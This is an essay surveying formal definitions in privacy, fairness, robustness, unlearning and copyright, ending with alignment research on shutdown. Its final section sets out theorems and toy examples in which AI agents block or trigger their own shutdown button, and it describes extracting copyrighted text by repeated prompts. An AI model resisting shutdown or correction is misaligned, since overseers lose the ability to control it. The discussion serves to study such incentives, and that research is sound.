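The Data Foundation reports that the American Statistical Association has called the size of the privacy budget "both a policy and social question". In *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, Hart (2026) complains that Bureau staff long presented ε as a technical matter when they were deciding how much risk was acceptable. This fairly describes how the decision looked from outside, although the Bureau did leave the final choice to a policy committee and published the result.

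### Relatives and old tables

In *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (2011), Kifer and Machanavajjhala showed that differential privacy does not always hide whether a person is in the data when records depend on one another. This contradicted a common explanation of differential privacy, that it hides a person's presence whatever the attacker knows and however the data arose.

In their example, Bob lives with nine relatives, and a contagious disease has infected either all ten of them or none. An analyst asks how many people at Bob's address have the disease. With ε = 1, the noise added to the count has a standard deviation of about 1.4, so an answer close to 10 makes it almost certain that Bob is ill. Deleting Bob's record would only lower the true count from 10 to 9, and his illness could still be inferred from his relatives' records.

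McSherry and others replied that the definition never covered this. It limits the effect of Bob's own data, and the analyst would have learned about the illness even if Bob had refused to take part. In 2020 Michael Tschantz, Shayak Sen and Anupam Datta made the reply precise by treating the definition as a claim about causes. If somebody changes Bob's record and leaves everything else alone, the output hardly changes, however closely the records are related. People need to assume the records are independent only if they read the definition as a limit on what an attacker can learn about Bob.

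The theorem still holds under this reply, but Bob may not find that comforting, because he probably cares whether strangers learn of his illness much more than whether they learned it from his row or his sister's. A data holder can protect whole households by using a smaller ε, which makes the results less accurate. Kifer and Machanavajjhala later proposed a framework called Pufferfish, in which the data holder lists the secrets to protect and the assumptions about how the data arose. Pufferfish is more flexible, but the data holder must again consider what the attacker believes, which differential privacy had let people avoid.

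Their other example concerns exact figures that are already public. Suppose an agency once published enough exact statistics for readers to know the differences between 10,000 counts, though not the counts themselves. It now releases all 10,000 with Laplace noise at ε = 0.1, which has a standard deviation of about 14 for each count. But a reader can use the known differences to turn every noisy count into a separate estimate of the first one, and the average of these 10,000 estimates has a standard deviation of only 0.14. Rounding the average to a whole number gives the true first count, and the differences then give all the others.

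The composition rule does not prevent this, because it adds up the ε values of differentially private releases, and an exact table has no finite ε. This was a practical worry for the Bureau, which had published decades of older tables and kept some figures exact in 2020. Kifer worked on the 2020 system, so he evidently thought the definition was worth using despite its limits.

### The ban on noise

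On 4 June 2026 the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Census Bureau, issued Department Administrative Order 216-26. It covers every statistical product that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis publish. The Department's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) defines noise infusion as "modifying a dataset by adding random values, or noise, to certain entries", and declares any use of it inconsistent with Department policies. The agencies must prefer coarsening, which means publishing less detail through rounding, grouping or ranges. They may suppress figures only as a last resort, when the law forbids coarsening or coarsening would ruin the product.

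The order states that the Department's primary objective is accurate and objective information, and it leaves the confidentiality laws in force. A spokesperson, Kristen Eichamer, told NPR that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in the Department's products and cast doubt on their integrity, but NPR received no examples when it asked for them.

The case for the order is stronger than that silence suggests. Readers can see what is missing from a coarsened table, but a noisy count looks like any other. Brookings' *What's the noise?* reports that supporters consider the older methods more transparent and easier to understand. Transparency is a good argument against swapping, because the Bureau kept the swapping rate secret. It is a weaker one against differential privacy, because the Bureau published how much noise it added, though the later adjustments make the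 final errors harder to calculate.

Critics expect the public to lose either detail or privacy. Attackers reconstruct records by solving equations, which Ted points out is much easier when every figure is exact. If one table gives the number of residents aged 15 to 64 and another gives the number aged 16 to 64, subtraction gives the number of 15-year-olds, even though both tables use broad ranges. To prevent this, an agency has to check each new table against everything it has already published, or publish much less. Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* cites a Bureau simulation for one set of workforce statistics, in which only 10 per cent of the published data could still be released without noise.

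Beth Jarosz of the Association of Public Data Users told NPR that some counties have only a couple of hundred people and might get no data. Abowd, by then a former chief scientist of the Bureau, expected most political mapmakers to find coarsened redistricting data unusable. Critics also objected that the order took effect at once, with no public comment period. Five population and data organisations said in a joint statement that the order subverted processes built over decades to earn public trust (PAA, 2026).

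### The Bureau carries out the order

The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, from August 2026, calls the order "a positive shift". It interprets the ban on noise broadly, counting swapping and synthetic data as noise. This rules out the Bureau's method from 1990 to 2010 as well as differential privacy, which it used in 2020. The Bureau acknowledges that the permitted methods can reduce the detail available for small areas and small groups.

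The statement applies the order only to new products, so the 2020 census results stand. The Bureau plans to release a demonstration product for the 2030 census in mid-2027 and use public comments to design the real one. The American Community Survey, a large yearly survey that supplies most local statistics on income, housing and health insurance, is to comply fully by 2029. The Bureau never managed to make that survey differentially private, but it used swapping and synthetic data in it, so the ban covers much more than differential privacy, which had caused the dispute.

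The Bureau will keep adding noise to the workforce statistics behind OnTheMap for now, because some states supply their records on that condition and it has yet to renegotiate those agreements. According to Hart, the Bureau can also use probabilistic rounding, except in the 2030 census, but its policy committee must approve each product that uses it. Such rounding might turn a count of 7 into 5 with probability 3/5 and into 10 with probability 2/5. Like noise, it changes true values at random, but the Bureau classes it as coarsening.

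Accounts differ on how much data will disappear. Hart attended a public session with the Bureau's leaders on 2 August and reports that they said the order would not end any statistical product. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026), based on attendees' notes from the same session, reports that officials confirmed the withdrawal of entire data sets. Both could be true if the Bureau keeps a product's name but drops many of its tables.

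The first visible effect was a delay to the American Community Survey. The Bureau normally publishes the survey's one-year results in September, but in August it said it could not yet give a date because it was still looking for methods that complied. More than 100 organisations protested in a letter from The Census Project (2026). The results came out on 29 October, and the Census Bureau (2026) kept the usual minimum population of 65,000 for an area to appear in the main tables. The five-year results will be a harder test because much smaller places depend on them. On 4 December, the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working to release them in January 2027.

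### Accepting a definition and refusing its cost

The Department objected to how differential privacy changes the numbers, without claiming that it fails to protect people or offering a better definition of protection. Encryption rarely draws this objection, because the recipient gets back exactly what the sender wrote and the only drawback is the computing time. A differentially private table is permanently less accurate for every user, and the benefit is that an attack does not happen.

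Differential privacy also made that loss of accuracy public. Swapping had distorted census data for twenty years, but users could not see how much and mostly treated the figures as exact. Once the Bureau published ε, they began to argue about it. Ted suspects the ban may be a way of pretending the trade-off does not exist. But the Bureau's leaders repeatedly discussed the trade-off at the August session, where Michael Hawes of the Bureau called the balance "inherently a policy decision". If he is right, elected governments and the officials they appoint are entitled to choose more accuracy and less detail, and no theorem can show that choice to be wrong.

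The experts had never been unanimous either. Privacy researchers accepted the definition, but many demographers, who know best what the data are for, thought the Bureau had imposed it on them. Still, objecting to the noise in 2020 did not mean wanting to ban all noise. IPUMS, the data project at Minnesota that Ruggles founded, signed the September letter about the delay, as did the American Statistical Association and the Population Association of America.

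The order specifies which methods the agencies must use, but not how much a reader may learn about one person. The Bureau's legal duty to prevent reconstruction has not changed. One of the unanswered questions Hart lists is what method the Bureau will use instead of formal privacy accounting to judge whether a coarsened table is safe.

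## 2012 to 2026: fairness, robustness, unlearning and copyright

Semantic security, simulation-based security and differential privacy each captured an intuition that many people already shared, such as the idea that a ciphertext should be useless to an eavesdropper. Researchers could build systems that met each definition and use the definition in proofs about larger systems. The guarantees survived when people ran several systems together, though researchers had to repair the definition of zero knowledge first, and differential privacy weakens with each analysis. Each definition also had people who needed it, whether engineers, statistical agencies or other theorists.

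Rogaway's advice to people who write definitions supports most of this list. He warns that choices which capture no strong intuition are usually wrong, and he had made such a choice himself. In 1995, to define when two participants in a protocol are partners in the same session, he and Bellare required only that some function for pairing them exist. Rogaway regretted this almost immediately, because the condition was hard to explain and use, and he later switched to explicit session identifiers. He also defends the standard definition for block ciphers, which lets the adversary choose every input, although real attackers rarely can. AES seems to meet it, and designers can easily build provably secure schemes on it.

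A definition also needs what Rogaway (2012) calls a market, which may consist of theorists. In *Constructing Cryptographic Definitions*, he counted more than 17,000 articles that mentioned zero-knowledge proofs, although he thought the idea had barely affected practice.

The conditions drawn from the three successes are more credible if they also explain what happened to other definitions, because common features are easy to find after the fact. Virtual black-box obfuscation had a clear intuition and many interested users, but no general obfuscator could meet the definition. Four later cases come from machine learning.

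### Treating similar people similarly

Cynthia Dwork, who had helped to define differential privacy, tried a similar approach to fairness. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, consider a classifier M that gives each person a probability of each outcome, such as a loan or a refusal. M is fair if

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for all people x and y,

where d measures how different two people are for the task in question, and D measures how different their chances are. If two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of a loan may differ by at most ten percentage points. Differential privacy is a special case, with databases in place of people and d equal to ε times the number of records in which they differ.

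The definition blocks abuses that a comparison of group totals misses. A bank that must lend to equal shares of two groups could deliberately pick the least creditworthy members of one group, then cite their defaults as a reason to stop lending to it. The definition requires the bank to give equally creditworthy people similar chances, whichever group they belong to. It is easy to meet, since a classifier that treats everyone identically satisfies it, and the bank can use linear programming to find the fair classifier that suits it best.

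But somebody has to supply the distance measure d. In differential privacy, d counts the records in which two databases differ, which nobody disputes. Dwork and her co-authors admitted that justifying the availability of d was one of the most challenging parts of their fairness framework. They imagined that a regulator or a civil rights organisation would propose a measure and the public would debate it. For university admissions, the measure would have to specify how far apart a student with top grades from a rich school and one with slightly lower grades from a poor school are, which people who argue about fair admissions already disagree about.

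*Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) uses only sampled values of d. No method of this kind can guarantee fairness for every pair of people, so the paper gives a weaker guarantee that holds on average over many sets of pairs.

The definition also fails under composition, as *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) notes. Suppose two equally qualified people visit a website with one advertising slot. An employer bids the same amount for each, but a nappy shop outbids the employer only for the one who has just had a baby. Each advertiser treats people fairly for its own purpose, yet the new parent never sees the job advertisement.

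### Fairness definitions that conflict

Other researchers avoided the need for d by comparing a classifier's errors between groups. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that rates how likely defendants are to reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high rating meant the same for both races, because about the same share of high-risk defendants in each group went on to reoffend.

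Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that these two findings are connected. Suppose a program examines 100 people from each of two groups and catches 80 per cent of the reoffenders in both:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Rated high-risk and reoffend | 40 | 16 |
| Rated high-risk but do not reoffend | 10 | 4 |
| Share of high-risk people who reoffend | 40/50 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
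| Share of non-reoffenders rated high-risk | 10/50 = 20% | 4/80 = 5% |

A high rating means the same in both groups, but among people who will not reoffend, members of group A are four times as likely to get one as members of group B. To equalise the false alarm rates at 20 per cent, the program would have to give high ratings to 16 of the 80 non-reoffenders in group B. Only half of the people rated high in group B would then reoffend, so a high rating would no longer mean the same in both groups.

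In general, let p be the share of a group who reoffend, PPV the share of high-risk people who reoffend, FNR the share of reoffenders whom the program misses, and FPR the share of non-reoffenders whom it rates high-risk. The reoffenders it catches make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each of them there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms, and these fall on the remaining 1 − p of the group, so

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

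If a classifier has the same positive predictive value and false negative rate for two groups, but the outcome it predicts is more common in one group, its false positive rates must differ. In the COMPAS data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. If the other two measures were equal, that difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

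Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores between 0 and 1. They wanted scores to be calibrated in each group, so that 30 per cent of the people who score 0.3 reoffend. They also wanted reoffenders to have the same average score, y, in both groups, and non-reoffenders the same average score, x. Calibration makes the average score in a group equal to p, so (1 − p)x + py = p, or

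(1 − p)x = p(1 − y).

This can hold for two different values of p only if x = 0 and y = 1, which means the scores predict everyone perfectly. The theorem also applies to human judges, and an approximate version rules out nearly satisfying all three conditions in ordinary cases.

The rival definitions of encryption proved equivalent, which persuaded cryptographers that they had all been thinking of the same thing. The fairness theorems are evidence that the rival definitions of fairness describe different things. A defendant who will not reoffend cares about the chance of being wrongly rated high-risk, while a judge cares about how likely defendants with a given rating are to reoffend. Further mathematics will not reconcile these concerns while reoffending rates differ between groups.

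By 2026 the field had many definitions of fairness but had not agreed on one. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) reports that different measures gave conflicting verdicts on the same model and data. The nearest thing to a common standard was the four-fifths rule from US employment law. Under this rule, if an employer hires half of its male applicants, hiring fewer than 40 per cent of its female applicants counts as evidence of discrimination. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes the rule as a general convention in fairness research. But *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that even the choice between a ratio and a difference can matter. Hiring rates of 2 and 1 per cent fail the rule, though they differ by only one point, while rates of 60 and 50 per cent pass it with a ten-point difference.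 There was enormous demand for fairness, and many of its definitions could be met, but people had no shared intuition of what it meant.

### Predictions that no auditor can refute

Dwork later returned to the subject with a definition much closer to cryptography. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, ask what it means to say that a patient has a 70 per cent chance of surviving five years, when she will either survive or not. In their answer, an auditor receives a patient i along with either the real outcome o or an outcome õ drawn by a coin toss weighted with the predicted probability. The predictor satisfies the definition if

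|Pr[A(i, o) = 1] − Pr[A(i, õ) = 1]| ≤ ε for every auditor A in a chosen class.

If half of all patients are certain to survive but no efficient test can identify them, predicting a 50 per cent chance of survival for every patient passes.

Some auditors see only outcomes, while others also see the prediction for each sampled patient. Stronger auditors can query the predictor about patients they invent, or read its code. When auditors see the sampled predictions, the definition is equivalent to multi-calibration, an existing fairness condition that requires calibration within every subgroup from a large collection. The predictor's size then needs to grow only in proportion to s/ε², where s is the size of the auditors. If auditors can make queries, the predictor's size in the known construction grows exponentially in 1/ε², and under plausible hardness assumptions no construction can keep the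 growth polynomial. The team concluded that queries make an audit much more demanding, and that courts that rely on risk scores should let auditors make queries.

This definition has a clear intuition and efficient constructions, and it is equivalent to a competing definition. But it works better as a definition of trustworthy prediction than of fairness, because it only covers whether predictions fit the recorded outcomes. If the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, a predictor of arrests can pass every audit and still reproduce that difference.

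### A small change to the pixels

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for people to notice could make an image classifier give a wrong answer. Researchers soon settled on a definition of resistance to this. A classifier f is robust at an image x, with radius r, if

f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ in which no pixel differs from x by more than r.

Robustness researchers wanted a classifier to give the same answer whenever two images mean the same thing. Nobody could express that formally, so they required the same answer whenever the pixel values differ only slightly. This definition could be applied without knowing what the images showed, and it gave attackers and defenders a common target. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner used it to examine nine defences from newly accepted papers, and broke six completely and one partly. Other researchers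 developed defences with proofs, including one that Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues built on the mathematics of differential privacy.

But the distance between two images' pixel values is a poor measure of how much their meanings differ. If pixels range from 0 for white to 1 for black, moving a thin black line one pixel to the right changes some pixels by the full 1, though the picture means the same. Images with different meanings can also be close together. If the permitted distance r is 0.5, every possible image is within r of a uniform mid-grey, so a classifier that is robust everywhere has to give every image the same label. Smaller distances can cause the same problem. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues altered handwritten digits within the permitted distance until people read them as different digits, but classifiers trained to be robust still gave the original labels.

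Real attackers also have little reason to respect the limit on how much an input may change. Justin Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that few realistic attacks require an imperceptible change. A spammer, for example, sends whatever gets through the filter rather than slightly altering a particular innocent message.

Researchers have nonetheless kept using the definition as a target. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes a contest in which programs try to prove that a network behaves as required for every input in a given region, or to find a counterexample. One set of problems was about text classifiers, and several programs solved many of these within seconds. For text, such regions typically contain numerical codes for sentences, and two nearby codes may stand for sentences with different meanings. Although the intuition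 behind robustness was strong and widely shared, researchers have converged on a definition they can test and prove things about, and most of them know that it isn't what users mean by robustness.

### Letting the classifier abstain

In 2020 Shafi Goldwasser, Adam Kalai, Yael Tauman Kalai and Omar Montasser dropped distance altogether. In *Beyond Perturbations*, the adversary may submit any inputs at all, and the classifier may decline to answer. Let h be the classifier, f the correct labelling and P the distribution of ordinary inputs. The new goal is to make two quantities small:

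- the share of test inputs that h accepts and labels wrongly
- the probability that h rejects an input drawn from P.

A classifier that rejects everything achieves only the first, and one that never rejects achieves only the second.

Their method trains h on labelled examples from P. It then searches the same family of classifiers for a rival c that agrees with h on almost all the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the unlabelled test inputs. It rejects the inputs on which they disagree, and repeats the search until no such rival remains. If h were still wrong on many accepted inputs, f would be a rival, because f fits the training examples perfectly. So when the search ends, h is right on nearly all the inputs it accepts. The method still accepts most ordinary inputs, because every rival agreed with h on almost all the training examples. With n training examples and n test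 inputs, the fraction of test inputs that are accepted but misclassified and the fraction of ordinary inputs that are rejected are each at most about √(d/n), ignoring logarithms, where d measures the complexity of the family. If d is 100 and n is a million, the bound is about 1 per cent.

This approach avoids the worst problem with the older definition, because nobody has to define "same meaning". But the method needs the test inputs in advance, the correct labelling has to belong to the family, and for a large neural network d can exceed n, in which case the bound gives no guarantee. The classifier may also reject honest inputs that are merely new. A hospital that buys a different X-ray machine might find that its classifier rejects every image. That is safe, but most people hoped for more from a robust classifier, and the small-distance definition has remained the usual benchmark.

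### As if the data had never been there

European law has given people a right to have companies erase their personal data since 2018, and a model trained on the data may still contain traces of it. The obvious remedy is to delete the record and train again. Unlearning methods aim for the same result at less cost. In 2020 Chuan Guo and colleagues adapted differential privacy to define success. Let A be the training algorithm, D the data, x the record to delete and U the unlearning procedure. U succeeds if

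e^(−ε) ≤ Pr[U(A(D), D, x) ∈ S] ÷ Pr[A(D without x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε

for every set S of possible models. Nobody should be able to tell the altered model from one that never saw the record.

For simple statistics this is easy. You can remove one salary from an average by multiplying the average by the number of people, subtracting the salary, and dividing by one fewer. For larger models, Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed splitting the data at random into parts and training a separate model on each. With 20 parts, deleting one person's data requires retraining only the model trained on the part that contains it.

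The definition of unlearning covers only the model after deletion, so it doesn't protect against someone who also has the earlier model. Suppose the average salary of ten people is 50,000 dollars, and after Bob withdraws, the average of the other nine is 49,000. Bob's salary has been completely removed from the second average, but anyone who saw both figures can calculate 500,000 − 441,000 and learn that he earns 59,000. Min Chen and colleagues demonstrated attacks of this kind on trained models in 2021.

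Unlearning by splitting people's data between models can fail when people decide to withdraw after seeing the results. Suppose 1,000 people are divided between two models, and the first has visibly memorised its 500. If those 500 all withdraw, the first model has no data left and the second keeps all of its own, whereas retraining from scratch would have spread the remaining 500 people over both. Varun Gupta and colleagues identified this problem in 2021 and showed how to fix it with differential privacy.

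Anvith Thudi and colleagues objected in 2022 on different grounds, arguing that nobody can confirm a deletion by inspecting the model. Different datasets can lead to the same weights, so a company could produce a plausible training record that omits Bob's data without changing the model. They concluded that auditors have to check the deletion process.

Goldwasser, Sanjam Garg and Prashant Vasudevan had already proposed a stricter definition in 2020. It requires the company's records, and everything other people have seen, to look as they would in an ideal world where the person never dealt with the company. This fits the intuition better, but a company that shared Bob's record before he withdrew can never satisfy it.

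Few people can afford to retrain a language model without the deleted material, so the comparison that the definition requires is mostly theoretical. Developers instead test whether the altered model still answers questions about that material, but these tests can be misleading. In 2024 Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found that altered models seemed to retain 21 per cent of the unwanted knowledge, but 83 per cent when the researchers stored the models' weights less precisely.

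People also want different things from unlearning. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that removing a record from the training data does not stop a model from producing similar content, because the model may have learned or inferred it from other data. Someone who wants her address erased and a company that wants its model to stop explaining how a weapon works both ask for unlearning, but retraining without particular records satisfies only the first. Theorists largely agree that unlearning should be judged by comparison with a model retrained without the deleted records. Developers of large models can rarely make that comparison, and the standard gives weak protection when people can compare the models from before and after a deletion, or choose what to delete in response to a model.

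### Copyright and the model that never saw the work

To prove infringement in the United States, a copyright holder must show that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar. Two poets who independently write the same poem both own what they wrote. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, turned this into a comparison. For each copyrighted work C, let safe_C be a model trained without access to C. A model p is k-near access-free if

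p(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏ × safe_C(y | x) for every prompt x, output y and work C.

Adding this up over all outputs similar to C shows that p copies C at most 2ᵏ times as often as safe_C, a model that never saw C. If safe_C produces a passage with probability 2⁻²⁰⁰ and k is 10, p produces it with probability at most 2⁻¹⁹⁰.

The formula resembles differential privacy, but it limits only the model's outputs. A network that stored the whole training set in its weights would violate differential privacy but could still be near access-free. The model may also use the ideas in a work freely, since copyright protects only their expression.

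The definition is easy to meet. A developer can split the training data in two, so that each work appears in only one half, and train a model on each half, q₁ on one and q₂ on the other. The developer then combines the models by taking the smaller of their two probabilities for each output and scaling the results to total 1. Suppose q₁ has memorised a poem and outputs it with probability 0.6 and each of two harmless answers with probability 0.2. For q₂, the probabilities are 0.0001, 0.5 and 0.4999. The smaller values are 0.0001, 0.2 and 0.2, which total 0.4001, so the combined model outputs the poem with probability 0.0001/0.4001, or about 1 in 4,000.

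The scaling is also the weak point, as *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) showed using an observation by Thomas Steinke. Suppose a prompt describes the poem's ideas without quoting it, and q₁ always responds by printing the poem, so it gives every other output probability 0. If q₂ gives the poem a probability of one in a billion, the smaller of the two models' probabilities is one in a billion for the poem and 0 for everything else. Scaling these values to sum to 1 makes the combined model print the poem every time. This does not contradict the theorem, because the k that the construction achieves depends on the prompt, and here it is about 30.

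A fixed k doesn't solve the problem either. With k = 0.1, a model may answer a yes-or-no question correctly with probability 0.536 when the safe model does so with probability 0.5. Someone who asks for each bit of a book about 5,000 times and takes the majority answer will recover nearly all of it. This works because near access-freeness covers one prompt at a time. Differential privacy avoids the problem by protecting the trained model itself, so every later prompt counts as post-processing and doesn't weaken the guarantee.

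Cohen proposed a replacement modelled on clean rooms, in which engineers build a compatible product without seeing the original. Imagine that the model had never seen a given work or anything derived from it. A user is β-blameless if, in that situation, she would still produce something similar to the work with probability at most β. Training is (κ, β)-clean if every such user copies in the real world with probability at most κ. Cohen proved that differentially private training is clean when no copyrighted work's expression appears in more than one training item, with

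κ = (e^ε × N + 1) × β + N × δ,

where N is the number of copyrighted works behind the data and δ is the small extra probability in the common variant of differential privacy.

If ε is 5, N is 200,000 and δ is negligible, the multiplier is about 30 million. Cohen guesses that a careful user can achieve a β of 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹. At 10⁻⁹ the theorem limits the risk of copying to about 3 per cent, but at 10⁻⁶ it gives no guarantee. Cohen considers it feasible to prepare suitable data sets of tens of thousands of items, but hopeless to prepare enough data to train a large model from scratch. Nobody, including the user, can check whether the user is blameless. The definition fixes the flaws in near access-freeness, but for now it is mainly a theoretical guide.

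Lawyers had a more basic objection, that a definition limiting a work's influence can forbid what copyright law allows. *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (2023) points out that the law encourages authors to build on the unprotected parts of earlier works, and sometimes on the protected parts, as in fair use. Cohen agrees but answers that such a definition only has to be sufficient to prevent infringement, so excessive strictness is a tolerable drawback, while a definition that permits infringement fails. That reply is reasonable for a company that wants to avoid lawsuits, but not for a court, which has to decide whether a particular use infringes.

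Researchers kept using near access-freeness anyway. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) lists its applications to access control, poisoned data and privacy. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) uses near access-freeness as the safety condition for a system that steers a strong model towards a safe one, word by word, within a budget. But Vijayavallabh (2026), in *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?*, calculated that the budget at the recommended setting rules out nothing. For an answer of 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), it is large enough to raise a probability of e⁻⁶⁰⁰ to 1. A typical protected passage in the test had a probability of about e⁻²⁰⁵ under the safe model, and the budget was too large to rule out any of the 758 passages. The theorem is correct, but the budget, like the census's ε of 17, is too large to be reassuring.

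Vijayavallabh also analysed a simpler method that draws 64 answers from the safe model and serves whichever looks best. This method has a meaningful limit because it can only serve an answer it has drawn, so no answer, however long, becomes more than 64 times as likely as under the safe model. But users never get answers from the stronger model, and the largest safe model that passed vetting was far smaller than the leading models.

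Near access-freeness has a following among researchers, but it composes badly and lawyers dispute that it captures copying. It also doesn't cover the model's weights, which Vyas and his co-authors set aside as a separate question. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) concludes that if a model contains copies of works in the legal sense, the model is itself an infringing copy. In that case, a company could infringe by distributing the weights even if the model never output a protected sentence.

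## 2015 to 2026: formal definitions proposed within alignment research

Alignment researchers have written formal accounts of several properties, including accepting shutdown, pursuing the intended reward, not deceiving people, and honestly reporting what a system knows. Accepting shutdown has the longest series of theorems, and people outside the field have begun to ask for it. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct that requires its models to accept shutdown.

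### The shutdown button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, called an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with attempts to correct it. They studied the crudest correction, a shutdown button, in a model where the agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, meaning the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The programmers supply a utility function U_N for normal work, which may contain mistakes, and another, U_S, that rewards shutting down. They have to combine the two so that:

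1. The agent shuts down when somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. Any agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximises U_N.

The obvious way to combine U_N, the utility function for normal work, with U_S, the one for shutting down, is to use U_N if nobody presses the shutdown button and U_S if somebody does. Suppose the agent gets a utility of 10 from working and c from shutting down, and the programmers will press the button half the time. The agent can also block the button or press it itself, but either action lowers its utility by 1. If c is 0, blocking the button gives 9 and leaving it alone gives 5 on average, so the agent blocks it. If c is 20, pressing the button gives 19 and leaving it alone gives 15 on average, so the agent presses it. The agent leaves the button alone only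 if c is between 8 and 12, and that range moves whenever the agent's prospects change.

Stuart Armstrong's technique of utility indifference adjusts the payment automatically. The agent gets U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S + f(a) if somebody does, where a is the agent's earlier action and

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a].

E stands for expected value. After any action a, the agent's expected utility is now E[U_N | not pressed, a] whether or not anyone presses the button, so it has no incentive to influence whether anyone does. Once the button is pressed, f(a) is a constant, and the agent does best by shutting down.

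Soares and colleagues then showed that this fails their own requirements. Suppose the agent is writing software for construction machines. Making the machines stop when the button is pressed takes a little effort, which lowers U_N slightly. Leaving that feature out lowers U_S a lot, but f(a) compensates for the loss, so the agent leaves it out and violates requirement 4.

The formula also fails requirement 3. Suppose the agent will earn 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so just watching the toss has an expected value of 5. The agent could instead build an arm that presses the button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, so the formula assigns this plan a value of 10. The agent therefore prefers to arrange its own shutdown whenever the coin lands tails.

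Soares and colleagues concluded that the problem was "wide open". They also lacked a definition of shutting down. An agent constructing a building might endanger people if it dropped all its machinery at once, but dismantling the building safely could keep part of the agent running for days.

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) proposed a rival definition that also places a requirement on the human. The agent must obey, the human must order a shutdown whenever the available information favours one, and immediate shutdown must do no harm on average. Together these conditions guarantee that the human benefits on average. Utility indifference achieves only a weak version of this, and only under further assumptions.

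### Preferences that lead to resistance

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems about a wider class of agents, whose preferences only have to meet some consistency conditions. The first theorem shows that an agent that prefers outcomes in which the button stays unpressed will try to prevent the press, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to cause it. One of the conditions is that the agent cares about interfering with the button only because of the effects.

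The second theorem implies that useful agents will usually have such a preference. Consider an agent that can find 0 to 5 facts in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it is indifferent between 3 facts in a short run and 2 in a long run, it must prefer 3 in a long run to 3 in a short one. Each short outcome can therefore tie with at most one long outcome, so in at least 30 of the 36 pairs of one short and one long outcome, the agent has a reason to want a longer or shorter run.

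The third theorem shows that a patient agent, one that accepts less now in return for more later, will in some cases also accept less now to influence a later press of the button. The amount it will give up increases with its patience.

Designers can use the theorems to look for a condition to break. Thornley proposes breaking completeness, which requires an agent to rank any two outcomes or treat them as exactly equal. Without it, an agent can lack a preference between a short run and a long one, and still lack one if the long run becomes slightly better. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents in this way. The agents collected coins on a small grid and could press a button that delayed their shutdown. The training rewarded them for choosing each possible run length equally often and for collecting as many coins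 as they could within that length. They learned to do both almost perfectly.

Thorstad objects that such an agent collects fewer coins than it could. If a short run yields 1 coin and a long run yields 100, the agent still picks the short run half the time, so it averages 50.5 coins instead of 100. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary meaning of the word.

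Thorstad also doubts that the first theorem shows any danger. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. An agent that gives weight to people's wishes could likewise prefer to keep running and still stop on request. The request would be evidence that continuing is harmful, and ignoring it would make the outcome worse by the agent's own standards. Such an agent violates the condition that it does not care about interfering with the button. Thornley had considered training agents to dislike interference, but doubted that anyone could be confident the dislike was general and strong enough.

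Thorstad is right that the theorem does not show how real agents will behave. But his reply works only if the agent respects human wishes, and people want a shutdown button mainly in case training has failed to make it do so.

### An agent that always asks

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, replaced the single utility function with five, for deference, keeping the off switch working, truthfulness, avoiding irreversible effects, and the task itself. The agent maximises

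α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅,

with weights far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for a safety failure. U₁ is +1 if the agent waits for a human to approve its action, and −1 if it acts without approval or switches itself off. Nayebi proved that in a game with one decision, the best policy always waits for approval, leaves the switch alone and tells the truth.

The proof works because the design rewards deference directly. This avoids the delicate balancing that made utility indifference fail, but the agent asks for approval before every action, so one that takes thousands of steps a day would need thousands of approvals.

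For T decisions in a row, with utilities that the agent has learned imperfectly, Nayebi's bound is

Pr[any failure] ≤ ε × C × (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹).

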